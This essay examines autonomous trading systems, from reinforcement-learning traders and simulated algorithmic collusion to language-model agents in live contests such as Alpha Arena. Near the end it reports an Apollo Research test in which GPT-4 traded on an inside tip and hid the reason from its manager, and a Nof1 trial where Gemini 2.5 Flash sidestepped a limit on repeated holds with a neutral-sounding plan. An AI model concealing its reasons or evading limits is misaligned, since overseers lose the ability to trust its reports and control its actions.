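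A week of human review costs little while signals last a year or more, so competition gives firms only a weak reason to remove it today. That reason would be stronger if signals decayed much faster. With a half-life of one month, a week's delay would cost about 15% of a signal's lifetime profits. Firms could also automate their research and gain nothing. In Meng and Chen's model, institutions that all use similar AI invest heavily but earn no excess return, much like the five firms that each had to pay for the faster connection.

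Automation can't make evidence from live trading arrive any faster, however. Software may invent a thousand slow strategies overnight, but testing each one would still take years of live trading, so a firm would have to rely on either backtests or someone's judgment. The case for fully automating replacement is better for fast strategies, which can be tested in weeks. Even there, the firm could let the system rewrite its own strategies while people fix its total capital and allow it only to place and cancel orders. The system would then change itself autonomously within bounds on what it can do. Those bounds would stop it from borrowing money or opening new accounts, but Wellman's worry about manipulation would remain.

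## Why are traders trained end to end by reinforcement learning rare in production?

A firm that lets software rewrite its fast strategies could go further and use end-to-end reinforcement learning. In the market-making program from the earlier sections, a model forecasts the price and a hard-coded rule turns the forecast into orders. End-to-end reinforcement learning replaces both with one model that learns by trial and reward to turn market data directly into orders. Reinforcement learning helped computers beat the best human players at Go, and of the methods that quantitative firms have had for years, it comes closest to letting a system work out for itself how to reach its goal.

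### Learning to sell 300 shares

*Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (Hoque, Ferdaus and Hassan, 2025) adapts the terms of reinforcement learning to finance. The state is what the program can observe, such as market prices and its own position. The action is what it does next, the reward is a number that scores the result, and the policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

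Suppose a program must sell 300 shares within two minutes, in blocks of 100. When buyers are plentiful, selling one block in a minute costs $1 in worse prices, selling two costs $4, and selling three costs $9. When buyers are scarce, these costs double. Buyers are equally likely to be plentiful or scarce in each minute, and the program must sell any remaining blocks in the second minute. The table gives the average total cost of each choice in the first minute.

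| Buyers in the first minute | Sell none | Sell 100 | Sell 200 | Sell 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | $13.50 | $7.00 | $5.50 | $9.00 |
| Scarce | $13.50 | $8.00 | $9.50 | $18.00 |

The best policy is to sell 200 shares when buyers are plentiful and 100 when they are scarce. It costs $6.75 on average, compared with $7.50 for a fixed schedule.

A programmer who knew the costs could work out this table directly. Reinforcement learning estimates it from experience. In Q-learning, one common version, the program keeps an estimate Q of the total future reward for each action in each state, and corrects it after every attempt:

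Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward just received, and s′ the state that follows. The maximum is over the next actions a′. α (alpha) is the learning rate, unrelated to a trader's alpha, and γ (gamma) is the weight on later rewards, which is 1 in this example. Suppose the estimate for selling 200 shares when buyers are plentiful is −$7. The program makes the sale at a cost of $4, and the one remaining block is expected to cost $1.50. This attempt gives a value of −$5.50, so with α at 0.1 the estimate moves to −$6.85.

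The program also has to try actions that look bad, or it will never find out whether its estimates are wrong. When it trades real money, trying once to sell all 300 shares while buyers are scarce costs $10 more than the best choice.

A real trading problem has far too many states for a table, so a neural network usually supplies the estimates. The reward is also more complicated, and Hoque and colleagues describe a typical one as return minus penalties for risk and trading costs, plus a term for following the rules, with weights that the designer chooses. The AFM gives the example of a learning market maker that can place its order at any of a hundred price levels. The programmer lists the levels but doesn't know in advance which one the model will pick.

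### How rare is it?

Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to nearly every part of trading. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Hambly, Xu and Yang, 2021) surveys work on order execution, hedging, market making and routing orders between exchanges. It attributes the method's appeal to its use of large amounts of data with fewer assumptions than older mathematical methods need. Hoque and colleagues reviewed 167 articles from 2017 to 2025 and found the most consistent gains in market making.

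Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, looked for confirmed deployments in any industry. He found them in video recommendation, advertising auctions, taxi dispatch and warehouse stock, but writes that finance "appears only as a historical backtest". One of his examples is a 2006 study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues, which used a year and a half of detailed Nasdaq order-book data to train programs to sell a block of shares within a few minutes, but did no live trading. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) describes a currency-trading system that also runs only in simulation, and lists delays, partly filled orders and kill switches among the features still to be added.

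None of the firms in a 2022 study by the AFM, the Dutch financial regulator, used reinforcement learning in their trading algorithms, though most thought it might become promising. The study covered only four major firms, according to the AFM's *Proprietary traders make large-scale use of machine learning in trading algorithms*. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) describes learning models in execution and market making, but reports that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread" and usually remains subject to approvals that people design. In the United States, the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2024) gathered information from six hedge-fund firms, including Citadel and Renaissance, and reported that funds use AI to assist in trading decisions.

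Some accounts are more enthusiastic. Global Risk Institute's *Reinforcement learning risks and challenges for financial institutions* states that institutions around the world already apply the method, and repeats reports that it helped preserve clients' results during the COVID-19 market turmoil. The disagreement is partly about what counts as using the method. A bank may let a learning program choose the size of the next small order without letting it decide what to buy. Rawat sets a strict standard, asking for documentation of what the learner controlled, how it reached production, which safeguards surrounded it and how the firm measured its effect.

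Secrecy makes it hard to estimate how rare these traders are. A firm that made a lot of money with one would have good reason to keep it secret, so published backtests may come disproportionately from people who couldn't make money with the method. The AFM's survey is the best evidence against a large number of hidden users, because firms were answering their regulator, but it covers four firms in one country and is four years old. It seems fairly safe to say that traders that learned to turn market data directly into orders, with no separate forecast or rule, were rare among ordinary high-frequency firms in 2022. It is unknown whether a few leading firms use them now.

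### Faint rewards and short histories

Farmer's rule for judging a strategy by its results explains much of the difficulty. If yearly returns average μ with a standard deviation of σ, the total after T independent years averages μT, while luck typically moves it by σ√T. Dividing the first by the second gives

t ≈ S√T

where S = μ/σ is the Sharpe ratio and t counts the standard deviations by which the results beat luck.

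| Sharpe ratio | Time to reach t = 2 | Time to reach t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 years | 36 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years and 3 months |
| 10 | 10 trading days | 23 trading days |

These times assume average luck, so about half of equally good strategies would need longer. They are also for judging one finished strategy, whereas a learning program has to compare many policies and work out which of its thousands of actions produced the gains. With a Sharpe ratio of 1, the average daily reward is about a sixteenth of its standard deviation, so one day's result gives almost no information about whether that day's trades were sensible.

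Finer data are of limited help to a slow trading strategy. A year contains about 98,000 trading minutes, but a program that holds each position for a month makes only about 12 separate bets on a share in that time. Trading hundreds of shares adds fewer separate bets than it appears to, because shares tend to rise and fall together. Such a strategy has only one history to learn from, whereas Go programs could play millions of new games against themselves, and DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company whose dispatch system is among Rawat's confirmed cases, handles tens of millions of orders a day.

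Part of that history is also out of date. Suppose a strategy starts with a Sharpe ratio of 1, and alpha decay halves its average return every two years while its risk stays the same. Its expected t rises to about 1.1 after three and a half years and then falls, because total noise is by then growing proportionally faster than total profit. The strategy makes money, but its record would reach t = 2 only with unusually good luck.

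Weak reward signals are not a problem for a fast strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 10. If they were the only obstacle, traders trained end to end by reinforcement learning would be common in high-frequency trading, but the AFM found none there.

### A recording can't react

Since mistakes in live trading lose money, researchers usually train on recorded markets, and a recorded order book doesn't respond to the program. In the book from the first section, buyers wanted 400 shares at $10.00 and 600 at $9.99. Suppose two snapshots a second apart both show those 400 shares. In the recording, a program can sell 400 shares at $10.00 in each snapshot and collect $8,000. On a real exchange, the first sale would use up the order at $10.00. Unless new buyers arrived, the second would bring in $9.99 a share, and the program would collect $7,996. The $4 difference is half a cent a share, and a market maker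 in that stock earns only about a cent a share.

An error like this is worse for a learning program than for a fixed rule. A fixed rule runs into the error only by accident, but training strengthens whatever scored well, so a program with enough attempts will tend to find the error and build its policy around it. The Nasdaq study by Nevmyvaka and colleagues made learning manageable by assuming that the program's own orders didn't change the wider market. That may be tolerable for a small order, but it leaves out the market impact of a large one, which an execution program is supposed to manage.

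To fix this, designers can add simulated traders who react, but the program then learns to beat those particular traders. Learning in the real market avoids this problem but costs real money. Rawat notes that an under-trained program bidding in advertising auctions can lose millions within hours. The designers of the currency-trading system propose moving from simulation to paper trading (live prices with imaginary money) and then to small live trials.

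### Thirty-two attempts

Like an automated search for signals, reinforcement learning can turn up strategies that pass a backtest by luck. Developers can easily make many attempts without noticing, because the methods are sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and even to the random numbers used at the start of training. According to Rawat, Alibaba's engineers had to try 32 combinations of settings before a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, beat a rival method at restocking warehouses.

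For Alibaba this was only a nuisance, because the firm could check the result on real inventory. But if a trading firm tries 32 combinations and every resulting policy is worthless, the best will still have a t-statistic of about 2.07 on average, assuming the results are independent. Over a four-year backtest, that is a Sharpe ratio slightly above 1, which is high enough to attract money. Alibaba later cut the number of attempts to seven by building a rule from inventory theory into the program, so that the network chose a target inventory level and the order was calculated by subtraction. Trading firms could do the same with a formula like Avellaneda and Stoikov's, but their programs would then be less end-to-end.

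Old records also contain little information about actions nobody has tried. Rawat simulated a shop that had to rank six discount policies from its logs. The simplest logs came from a randomized test of every discount, yet one common method ranked the policies no better than chance. The best policy was to offer no discounts, which led customers to expect much smaller discounts than they had during the test. About 75% of the time, this policy put the shop in conditions that the test had almost never produced. Similarly, the records of a market maker who never held more than 2,000 shares contain almost no information about what happens at 20,000.

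In Rawat's comparison of published gains, improvements range from tens of percent to more than 100% in simulations and backtests, but are typically one or two percent when companies test against a live rival system.

### Explaining an order

A trader trained end to end is harder to check than a forecasting model. If a forecasting model predicts a price of $10.013 and the price a second later is $10.012, the error is a tenth of a cent. Risk staff can check thousands of such errors a day, and when the errors grow, they know the forecasting model needs repair. An end-to-end policy outputs only an order. If it sells 200 shares where it used to sell 100, staff can't tell whether that was a mistake without knowing what would have happened if it had sold 100.

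The AFM found that most of the firms it studied weren't much concerned about explaining their models. The firms argued that a supervisor should judge an algorithm by its orders, however it arrived at them. The AFM counters that when an algorithm seems to disrupt trading, somebody must explain its behaviour to establish whether the trading was legitimate. The firms' attitude is easier to defend when the model only forecasts and people wrote the rule that acts on the forecast. Even the firms saw a substantial risk that a naively trained reinforcement learner would learn to manipulate the market. Because retraining can weaken earlier safeguards, the AFM wants firms to keep records of every version, retraining and change of objective.

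Drexler accepts that end-to-end training tends to produce black boxes, but argues that people can still control an opaque system by restricting its information and resources from outside. A cap of 2,000 shares, for example, works even if no one understands the network. But a cap only limits how much a bad policy can lose, and a firm also has to decide whether to give the policy any capital. Without an explanation it can understand, the firm has to judge the policy by its results, which take years to collect for a slow strategy.

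### Execution and hedging

Rawat says reinforcement learning is worth using only when a firm's actions change what it faces later and some of the reward is delayed. If a small trader's purchase barely affects the market, a good forecast and a simple rule capture nearly all the profit. But execution meets the condition, because every sale changes how many shares remain and what the next buyers will pay.

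Order execution also avoids the hardest part of the evidence problem. The client has already decided to trade, so the program doesn't have to predict which shares will rise, and a broker can randomly assign orders to an old and a new algorithm. If the new one saves half a basis point on average, and the cost of a single order has a standard deviation of 20 basis points, the broker needs about 25,600 orders in total to reach t = 2. That takes 13 days at 2,000 orders a day.

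Banks have therefore been the most open about using learning to execute trades. In 2017 the Financial Times reported that JPMorgan was using LOXM, a program that had learned from real and simulated trades, to execute clients' orders in European shares. *Machine learning could solve optimal execution problem*, an article in the trade magazine Risk, reported that the bank was testing reinforcement learning to optimize its trading schedule. In 2020 RBC Capital Markets launched Aiden, an execution service that uses deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, and at first aimed to match the day's volume-weighted average price. Most of the public evidence that either program saves clients money comes from the banks themselves.

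Hedging meets Rawat's condition too. Suppose a bank has sold an option and loses $50 on it whenever the share price rises by $1. The bank can hold 50 shares to cancel the loss, but as the price moves, the number it needs changes to 53, then 49. Under a textbook formula that assumes free trading, the bank would adjust its holding continually. When trading costs money, it is better to leave small gaps alone, and how large a gap to leave depends on trading costs, the time left and the bank's other option positions. Kolm and Ritter, in *Modern Perspectives on Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, list hedging among the standard problems in which a choice made now affects later ones.

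In "deep hedging", which Hans Buehler and colleagues described in 2018, a neural network learns such a policy on simulated price paths. In a standard market model without trading costs, it came close to the known best hedge, and it could also handle cases with trading costs, where exact answers are hard to find. Relying on a simulator is less of a weakness here because the bank wants to reduce its risk rather than find a pattern that rivals have missed, and its own hedges usually move the price very little. The designers can also calculate how a slightly different trade would have changed the result on each path, which gives the network much more information than a single reward would. Trade press reported in 2019 that JPMorgan was applying machine-learned hedging to some of its index options.

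Companies outside finance limit their learning systems in the same way. At DiDi, an older matching program still assigns drivers to passengers every two seconds, and reinforcement learning only supplies estimates of long-run value. Meta trains a neural network to adjust the settings of its existing bidding program and then deploys only the adjusted settings. A Chinese hotel chain let its learning system set only the average discount, because managers wouldn't act on room allocations they couldn't explain. In a trial at five hotels, revenue per available room rose 11.8%.

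The rarity of end-to-end traders is decent evidence for Drexler's view that developers get the most from learning by using it within well-defined tasks. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the obstacles would keep firms from using end-to-end traders even if such traders would win once they worked.

### Learning to collude

The best-known study of what reinforcement learners might do to a market is a set of simulations. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, start from a standard model by the economist Albert Kyle. A few speculators know what a share is worth. They send in orders alongside noise traders, and the price responds to the combined flow of orders. The researchers replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and ran the game over and over. As Dou and colleagues set it out, program i solves

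V(s) = max over x of { E[u | s, x] + ρE[V(s′) | s, x] }

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, x is the size of its order, u is its profit this round, E stands for the average, and ρ (rho) is the weight on the future. The programs can't send one another messages, and nobody tells them to cooperate. They nevertheless settled on trading that earned more than competition would allow.

Speculators can make more by colluding than by competing. In a hypothetical example, two speculators know that a share is worth $1 more than its price, and every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by 10 cents. If they compete, each buys 3,333 shares and makes about $1,111. If they collude and each buys only 2,500, the price rises less and each makes $1,250. But a speculator who secretly buys 3,750 while the other buys 2,500 makes $1,406.

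A price-trigger strategy can prevent such cheating. If the price rises by more than 50 cents, both speculators take it as a sign of cheating and return to competitive orders for a while. The cheat gains $156 once but then loses $139 a round, so two rounds of punishment are enough to make cheating unprofitable. Dou and colleagues find that the programs learn this pattern when noise trading is low and many investors trade without regard to information. The noise condition makes sense, because cheating raises the price by only an extra 12.5 cents, which nobody could detect if random orders regularly moved it by 30 cents.

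Under other conditions the programs collude through bad learning, which the researchers call over-pruning bias. Suppose a large order earns $100 on average and a small one $80, but the large order's results vary far more. The program estimates both correctly until a large order happens to lose $1,000. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for large orders falls from $100 to −$10. The program now chooses small orders and, as it experiments less, may never try enough large ones to correct the mistake. The error from an equally lucky result would correct itself, because the program would keep placing large orders and see ordinary profits again. If all the programs learn this way, they all trade too cautiously and earn more together than they would by competing. An earlier draft blames both "artificial intelligence and stupidity" for the harm to prices and market liquidity.

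The columnist Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because he says it means a secret agreement, and the researchers themselves say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right that existing law may not cover such programs, but investors who trade at worse prices lose the same money whatever the behavior is called. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) raises a more serious doubt. This review deliberately excluded studies that only simulate learners, because people might be able to carry out the same strategies. By that standard, the simulations show that collusion can arise without intent, but not that machines would collude more than people do.

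Yang (2025) notes in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a workshop discussion of the study, that it examines the programs after their learning has stabilized, in a game that repeats forever. Real markets may change before learning stabilizes, so programs should rarely learn a system of punishments there. Shared caution is more worrying because it comes from programs learning badly from noisy rewards, which are abundant in real markets. The study was under revision for the American Economic Review in July 2025, and nobody has yet shown this kind of collusion among learning programs in a real stock market.

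### Does training on reward produce a reward-seeker?

Drexler devotes a chapter to arguing against the common description of a reinforcement learner as a system that wants reward. In his account, the training system uses rewards to adjust a program, but the resulting program is separate and needn't seek or value rewards, or be an agent at all.

The 300-share seller fits this description. Once training ends, the firm can store its policy as two rules, "sell 200 if buyers are plentiful" and "sell 100 if they are scarce". The seller no longer receives rewards, and the rules would work just as well if a person had written them.

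The description fits less well if the firm deploys the estimates instead. A Q-learning trader picks the action with the highest estimated future reward, so it chooses actions by predicting their results, which meets one of the first section's definitions of an agent. Both versions sell the same shares at the same times. The trader is still bounded because its estimates cover one order over two minutes and its actions are four possible sale sizes. Drexler's conclusion therefore holds up better than his distinction between the trained program and the reward, at least for tasks this small.

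He also grants that systems built with reinforcement learning remain potentially dangerous, and the trading cases support this. In the AFM's 2026 study of spoofing, a program with shares to sell may learn that placing buy orders first makes other programs push the price up. It needs no concept of deception, because training reinforces whatever sequence of orders made money. Wellman feared that programs would learn this kind of manipulation.

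Whether such a trader changes itself depends mostly on whether the firm freezes its policy after training. Freezing it lets staff test the exact program that will trade. A program that keeps learning in the live market may adapt faster when conditions change, but it will no longer be the version that passed the tests.

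## How have language-model agents done when they trade on their own?

Another way to build an autonomous trader is to give a trading account to a general-purpose language model instead of training a system on market rewards. A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools and memory to pursue a goal on its own over many steps. Its training text already covers earnings reports, chart patterns and central banks, so nobody has to teach it to trade from a short and noisy market history. Since 2025, researchers, start-ups and ordinary investors have let these agents run accounts, which is the most direct test so far of agents with open-ended goals in markets.

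### How a trading agent works

Most of a trading agent is ordinary software around the model. Alpha Arena, a real-money contest run by the start-up Nof1, began in October 2025. According to Nof1's post *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the software sent each model a long message every two or three minutes. The message contained recent prices and trading volumes for six cryptocurrencies, the state of the account, and instructions about fees and bet size. The model replied with an order, a reason and an exit plan, and the software passed the order to an exchange. The agents traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and let a trader bet on a rise or a fall with borrowed money.

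In one trade that Nof1 describes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 each, a position worth about $67,000. It set a profit target at $111,000 and a stop at $106,361, where it would lose about $1,000. Over nearly 16 hours, the software prompted the model 443 times, and each time it held. The price then reached the target and the software closed the position, for a gain of about $1,840 before fees on a price rise of less than 3%.

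These agents had no web search and no record of their earlier decisions. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave its agents tools that fetch prices and news, and a memory of recent observations. The *LiveTradeBench* agents write out their reasoning and then choose what percentage of the money to put in each asset.

Language-model trading agents are a mixed case on the five questions from the first section. Nof1 gave its models a wide goal, to maximize profit. But the models could only open, hold or close positions in six coins, they couldn't change themselves, and Nof1 set their capital. The contests therefore test whether a general model's judgment makes money, not how an agent would do if it could raise funds, buy data or write its own trading programs.

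### Alpha Arena

Six models started the first season with $10,000 each and traded until November 3, 2025. The final balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Other reports differ by a few hundred dollars.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
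| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about 30% of their money. Someone who bought bitcoin at the start and held it would have roughly broken even, according to 80eight's *It turns out AI trading bots behave just like humans*.

Fees took a large part of the agents' money. Even the winner, Qwen, paid $1,654 in fees, more than 40% of what it made before fees, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. Borrowing raises fees because the exchange charges for the whole position, including the borrowed part. At a fee of 0.045% each way, opening and closing Claude's $67,000 position would cost about $60, or 0.6% of the account. At that size, Gemini's 238 trades would have cost more than its entire $10,000. In trial runs, Nof1 found that agents took quick, tiny gains that fees wiped out, so it rewrote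 the prompt to encourage fewer and larger bets.

Qwen's win is weak evidence of skill. Nof1 had already noticed that Qwen consistently placed the largest bets, and a trader that does that is likely to finish near the top or bottom whether or not its forecasts are good.

A later round moved to US technology shares. Eight models competed in four two-week contests, with $10,000 per contest. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money, according to a Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Under the same prompt, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Grok had the best result of the round, in the contest that showed each model how its rivals were doing. In May 2026, Nof1 was still preparing a second season, in which the models would be able to search the web and take several steps before trading.

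The blogger Jim Moran has followed 11 such contests, including some by other organizers. At least one model made money in each, but the median model was profitable in only two.

### Comparing agents with simple rules

Alpha Arena's agents could borrow heavily in volatile markets, so some large losses were likely however well they chose. Academic benchmarks mostly leave out the borrowing and compare the agents with rules that need no intelligence. In LiveTradeBench, agents divide a simulated portfolio among 15 US shares and cash at live prices. *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) started each agent with a simulated $100,000 and replayed four months of prices and news for 20 shares in the Dow Jones index. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) also used a simulated $100,000 and replayed 2020, 2022, and January to November 2026. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies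 Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a new framework, FINSABER, to test two published agent designs over two decades.

| Test | Agents | Period | Trading costs | Agents' results | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 21 models | 50 trading days, 2025 | None | 1.8% to 6.3%, median 3.6% | The S&P 500 rose about 5% |
| Chen and colleagues | 13 models | 82 trading days, 2025 | None | −2.8% to 2.5%, median 1.9% | Holding the same 20 shares made 0.4% |
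| Li and colleagues | 2 designs | 2004–2024 | Broker's commission | −0.1% and 4.5% a year | Holding the same randomly chosen shares made 6.7% a year |
| Wang | 6 models, 91 runs | 2020, 2022 and 2026 | Fees, price gaps and market impact | No significant gain from choosing shares | A trend-following rule made more than every agent |

In a rising market, all 21 models in LiveTradeBench made money on shares, but only four made more than 5%. The same models also bet on Polymarket, a site where people trade on whether events will happen. Only four made a profit there, and the median model lost 22% in 50 days. GPT-4.1 did best on shares but lost 34% on Polymarket. Models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also lost money betting on a simulated Premier League season, according to Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026).

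Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that most models struggled to beat the simple strategy, but in their results eight of the 13 had higher returns. The leads are small. Kimi K2 led by 1.5 points, but the standard deviation of its return between runs was 1.7 points. Trading costs could also erase the leads. An agent that replaced its whole portfolio ten times, paying 0.1% on each sale and each purchase, would lose about 2 points, nearly all of the best model's 2.1-point lead. In a separate test on falling prices in early 2025, every agent did worse than the simple strategy.

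Li and colleagues show that earlier successes were fragile. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over about six months. When Li and colleagues repeated the test, FinMem, one of the two designs they tested, made 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. In tests covering two decades, the agents were too cautious when markets rose and too bold when they fell. The underlying models' training data probably covered most of those years, which should have helped the agents, so their poor results are fairly convincing.

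### Telling skill from a rising market

An agent that holds shares earns money when shares rise, whether or not it chose them well. Wang separates the two with a regression on daily returns:

agent's return − cash return = α + β₁·market + β₂·size + β₃·growth + β₄·momentum + noise

The four factors are the returns from holding the whole market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. Each β (beta) measures how much the agent's portfolio moved with one of them, and α (alpha) is the return left over, which could come from skill in choosing shares. If the market beats cash by 10%, an agent that keeps 90% of its money in ordinary shares beats cash by 9% without any skill. If it beats cash by 10% instead, its alpha is one percentage point, which luck could easily produce in a single year.

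In Wang's 91 runs, no alpha was statistically significant, and the four factors explained 78% of the return in the median run. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision on a random share from the same sector on the same day. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, while an agent with no skill would average the 50th. The agents favoured companies with good news, but they earned as much in tests that removed the headlines. In StockBench, Kimi K2's return fell from 1.9% to 1.4% without news, but that drop is well within the variation between its runs.

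Wang's models were small and mid-size, and they chose weekly among 56 large companies that thousands of analysts follow. The largest models of 2026 might do better, and so might agents in markets that get less attention.

The tests also show why earlier backtests looked better. Wang tested a rule that buys a share after a headline about good earnings and bets against it after a bad one. The rule earned 0.32% a trade when the data matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline became available only at its time of publication. Many of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the first version traded on news before it was published. Lookahead bias can also come from the model itself, because its training data can include what happened in the test period. Man Group's researchers had to deal with this problem too. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved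 during 2022 without showing it any data. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

A live contest avoids both problems but is usually far too short. By the Sharpe-ratio arithmetic in the previous section, a good slow strategy needs years to stand out from luck, and the first Alpha Arena season lasted under three weeks. Pairs of Wang's runs with the same model, differing only in the random numbers used to generate its answers, ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Short contests are more informative about costs and habits, because fees don't depend on luck and an agent makes thousands of decisions in a few weeks.

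### Agents with customers' money

The largest public record of how trading agents behave comes from a company that runs them. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe two systems that their own laboratory built. In the first, customers funded 3,505 agents with real cryptocurrency, and the agents traded 12 memecoins (tokens with little purpose beyond speculation) for 21 days in February and March 2026. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its money. Each purchase or sale cost 2.3%, so a token had to rise by about 4.8% before an agent broke even.

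The second system ran from June to August 2026, mostly with imaginary money at live prices. Its agents won 41% of their trades over the last four days of the record, compared with 50% for a sample of human traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents were ahead, compared with 53% of the people. The human sample came from a leaderboard, which may favour good traders, but the simulation favoured the agents because it ignored some costs of real trading. Fees explain only about a third of the agents' losses, which Barton and colleagues put at $217,000 with ordinary fees and $148,000 with none.

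The agents were also poor at managing risk. They typically borrowed enough to hold positions five times the size of their stake, regardless of how volatile the coin was. With that much borrowing, a 20% move against the position wipes out the stake, and the exchange closes the position. This happened to 0.7% of positions in the least volatile coins and 4.3% in the most volatile.

The amount an agent borrowed depended mainly on a risk setting that its owner chose. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to calculate how far the price could move before the exchange closed its position. Agents that did the calculation made bets of the same size as agents that didn't, and lost their stake more often. But Wang found that a rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain or risky markets cut one agent's shareholdings by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. The two results are compatible if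 the models are better at following a specific instruction than at drawing a conclusion from a calculation.

The choice of language model may affect an agent's trading less than the software around it. Barton and colleagues gave several leading models the same 416 trading situations and couldn't distinguish the quality of their decisions. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that results in live tests with shares and cryptocurrencies varied more with the agent's design than with the model.

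Retail brokers began letting customers trade through AI agents in 2026. Robinhood and Webull let customers connect Claude or OpenAI's Codex to an account, and Moomoo added agentic trading in April, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished. Moomoo's US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates that agents could carry out about 20% of the broker's trading volume by the end of the year. His forecast covers only Moomoo, and he is promoting the feature.

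Customers' accounts are encouraging but unreliable, because people who lost money are less likely to talk to a reporter. Dean Ahrens, a 19-year-old investor, said he turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months, partly through an options trade that returned more than 500%. His agent looks for large trades, scores them and buys only when they meet his criteria, so it is closer to a bounded strategy written in plain English than to an agent that invents its own methods. Robinhood also keeps agents' money in a separate account and notifies the customer of every trade.

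Running the model also costs money. *Agentic Trading* (2026) calculates the yearly cost as the number of trading days times the requests per day times the price per request. At an assumed price of one cent, an agent that calls its model every three minutes, day and night, costs $1,752 a year. A $10,000 account would need a 17.5% annual return to cover this cost, though it is trivial for a large fund.

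### What professionals make of it

Funds advertised as run by AI without people are older than language-model agents. In January 2016, the Hong Kong firm Aidyia started a fund whose software chose every trade. Its chief scientist, Ben Goertzel, told Wired that the fund would keep trading even if everyone at the firm died. He claimed a 2% gain on the first day, but little is publicly known about the fund's later results.

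Sentient Technologies, a San Francisco company that had raised more than $140 million, used simulated evolution to develop trading programs and opened a fund to outside investors. In September 2018, Bloomberg reported that the fund was liquidating. It managed less than $100 million and had gained about 4% in 2017 and almost nothing in 2018. The fund apparently earned too little to attract more money. Many hedge funds with human managers close for the same reason, so its failure is weak evidence about AI.

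*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported in November that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, citing rogue AI agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but an investor selling a large block of bonds may need a dealer who trusts them, and better forecasts don't provide that trust.

Some evidence supports the worry about rogue agents. In a 2023 test by the safety organization Apollo Research, GPT-4 played a trader under pressure. In roughly three-quarters of runs it traded on an inside tip about a merger, and it usually hid the reason from its manager. Apollo's researchers reported in 2025 that Meta's Llama 3.3 also concealed such trades, and that a detector based on the model's internal activity could usually distinguish its deceptive reports from honest ones.

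Nof1 came across a milder case by accident, in a trial that forbade more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The test model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and its private reasoning included complaints about the limit. It issued a new trading plan with a neutral explanation, then went back to holding. No money was at stake in the manoeuvre, but Nof1 hadn't foreseen this way around the limit.

Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that language models "can't really make money by themselves" and need a lot of supporting software and data. Moran expects the same agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and cheaper trading. Some models already seem more useful on narrower tasks. In a test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. This may be less impressive than it sounds, since about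 three-quarters of large US companies beat analysts' earnings forecasts in a typical quarter.

Firms can now buy capable general agents, but they still keep people in charge of the money. This fits Drexler's view, but it doesn't yet show how firms would respond to competitive pressure, because an agent that doesn't beat a simple rule creates none. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, has seen no trading bot with a lasting edge, and he expects the first people to build one to keep quiet about it.

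## How did Knight Capital lose over $460 million in 45 minutes?

The language-model agents in those contests had broad goals and usually lost thousands of dollars. A far larger loss came from a program that only had to fill customers' orders. Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in Jersey City, handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its systems spent 45 minutes making trades that no customer had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

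The most detailed public account is the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which settled the agency's case against Knight. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC wanted to establish which rules the firm had broken, so the order is better at explaining what staff failed to do than why. An engineer's post on Kitchen Soap, *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), points out that electronic trading has no independent accident investigator like the one for US aviation.

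### Old code with a new trigger

The system that failed, SMARS, was an order router. It took a customer's order, called the parent, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until it had filled the parent. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent was filled.

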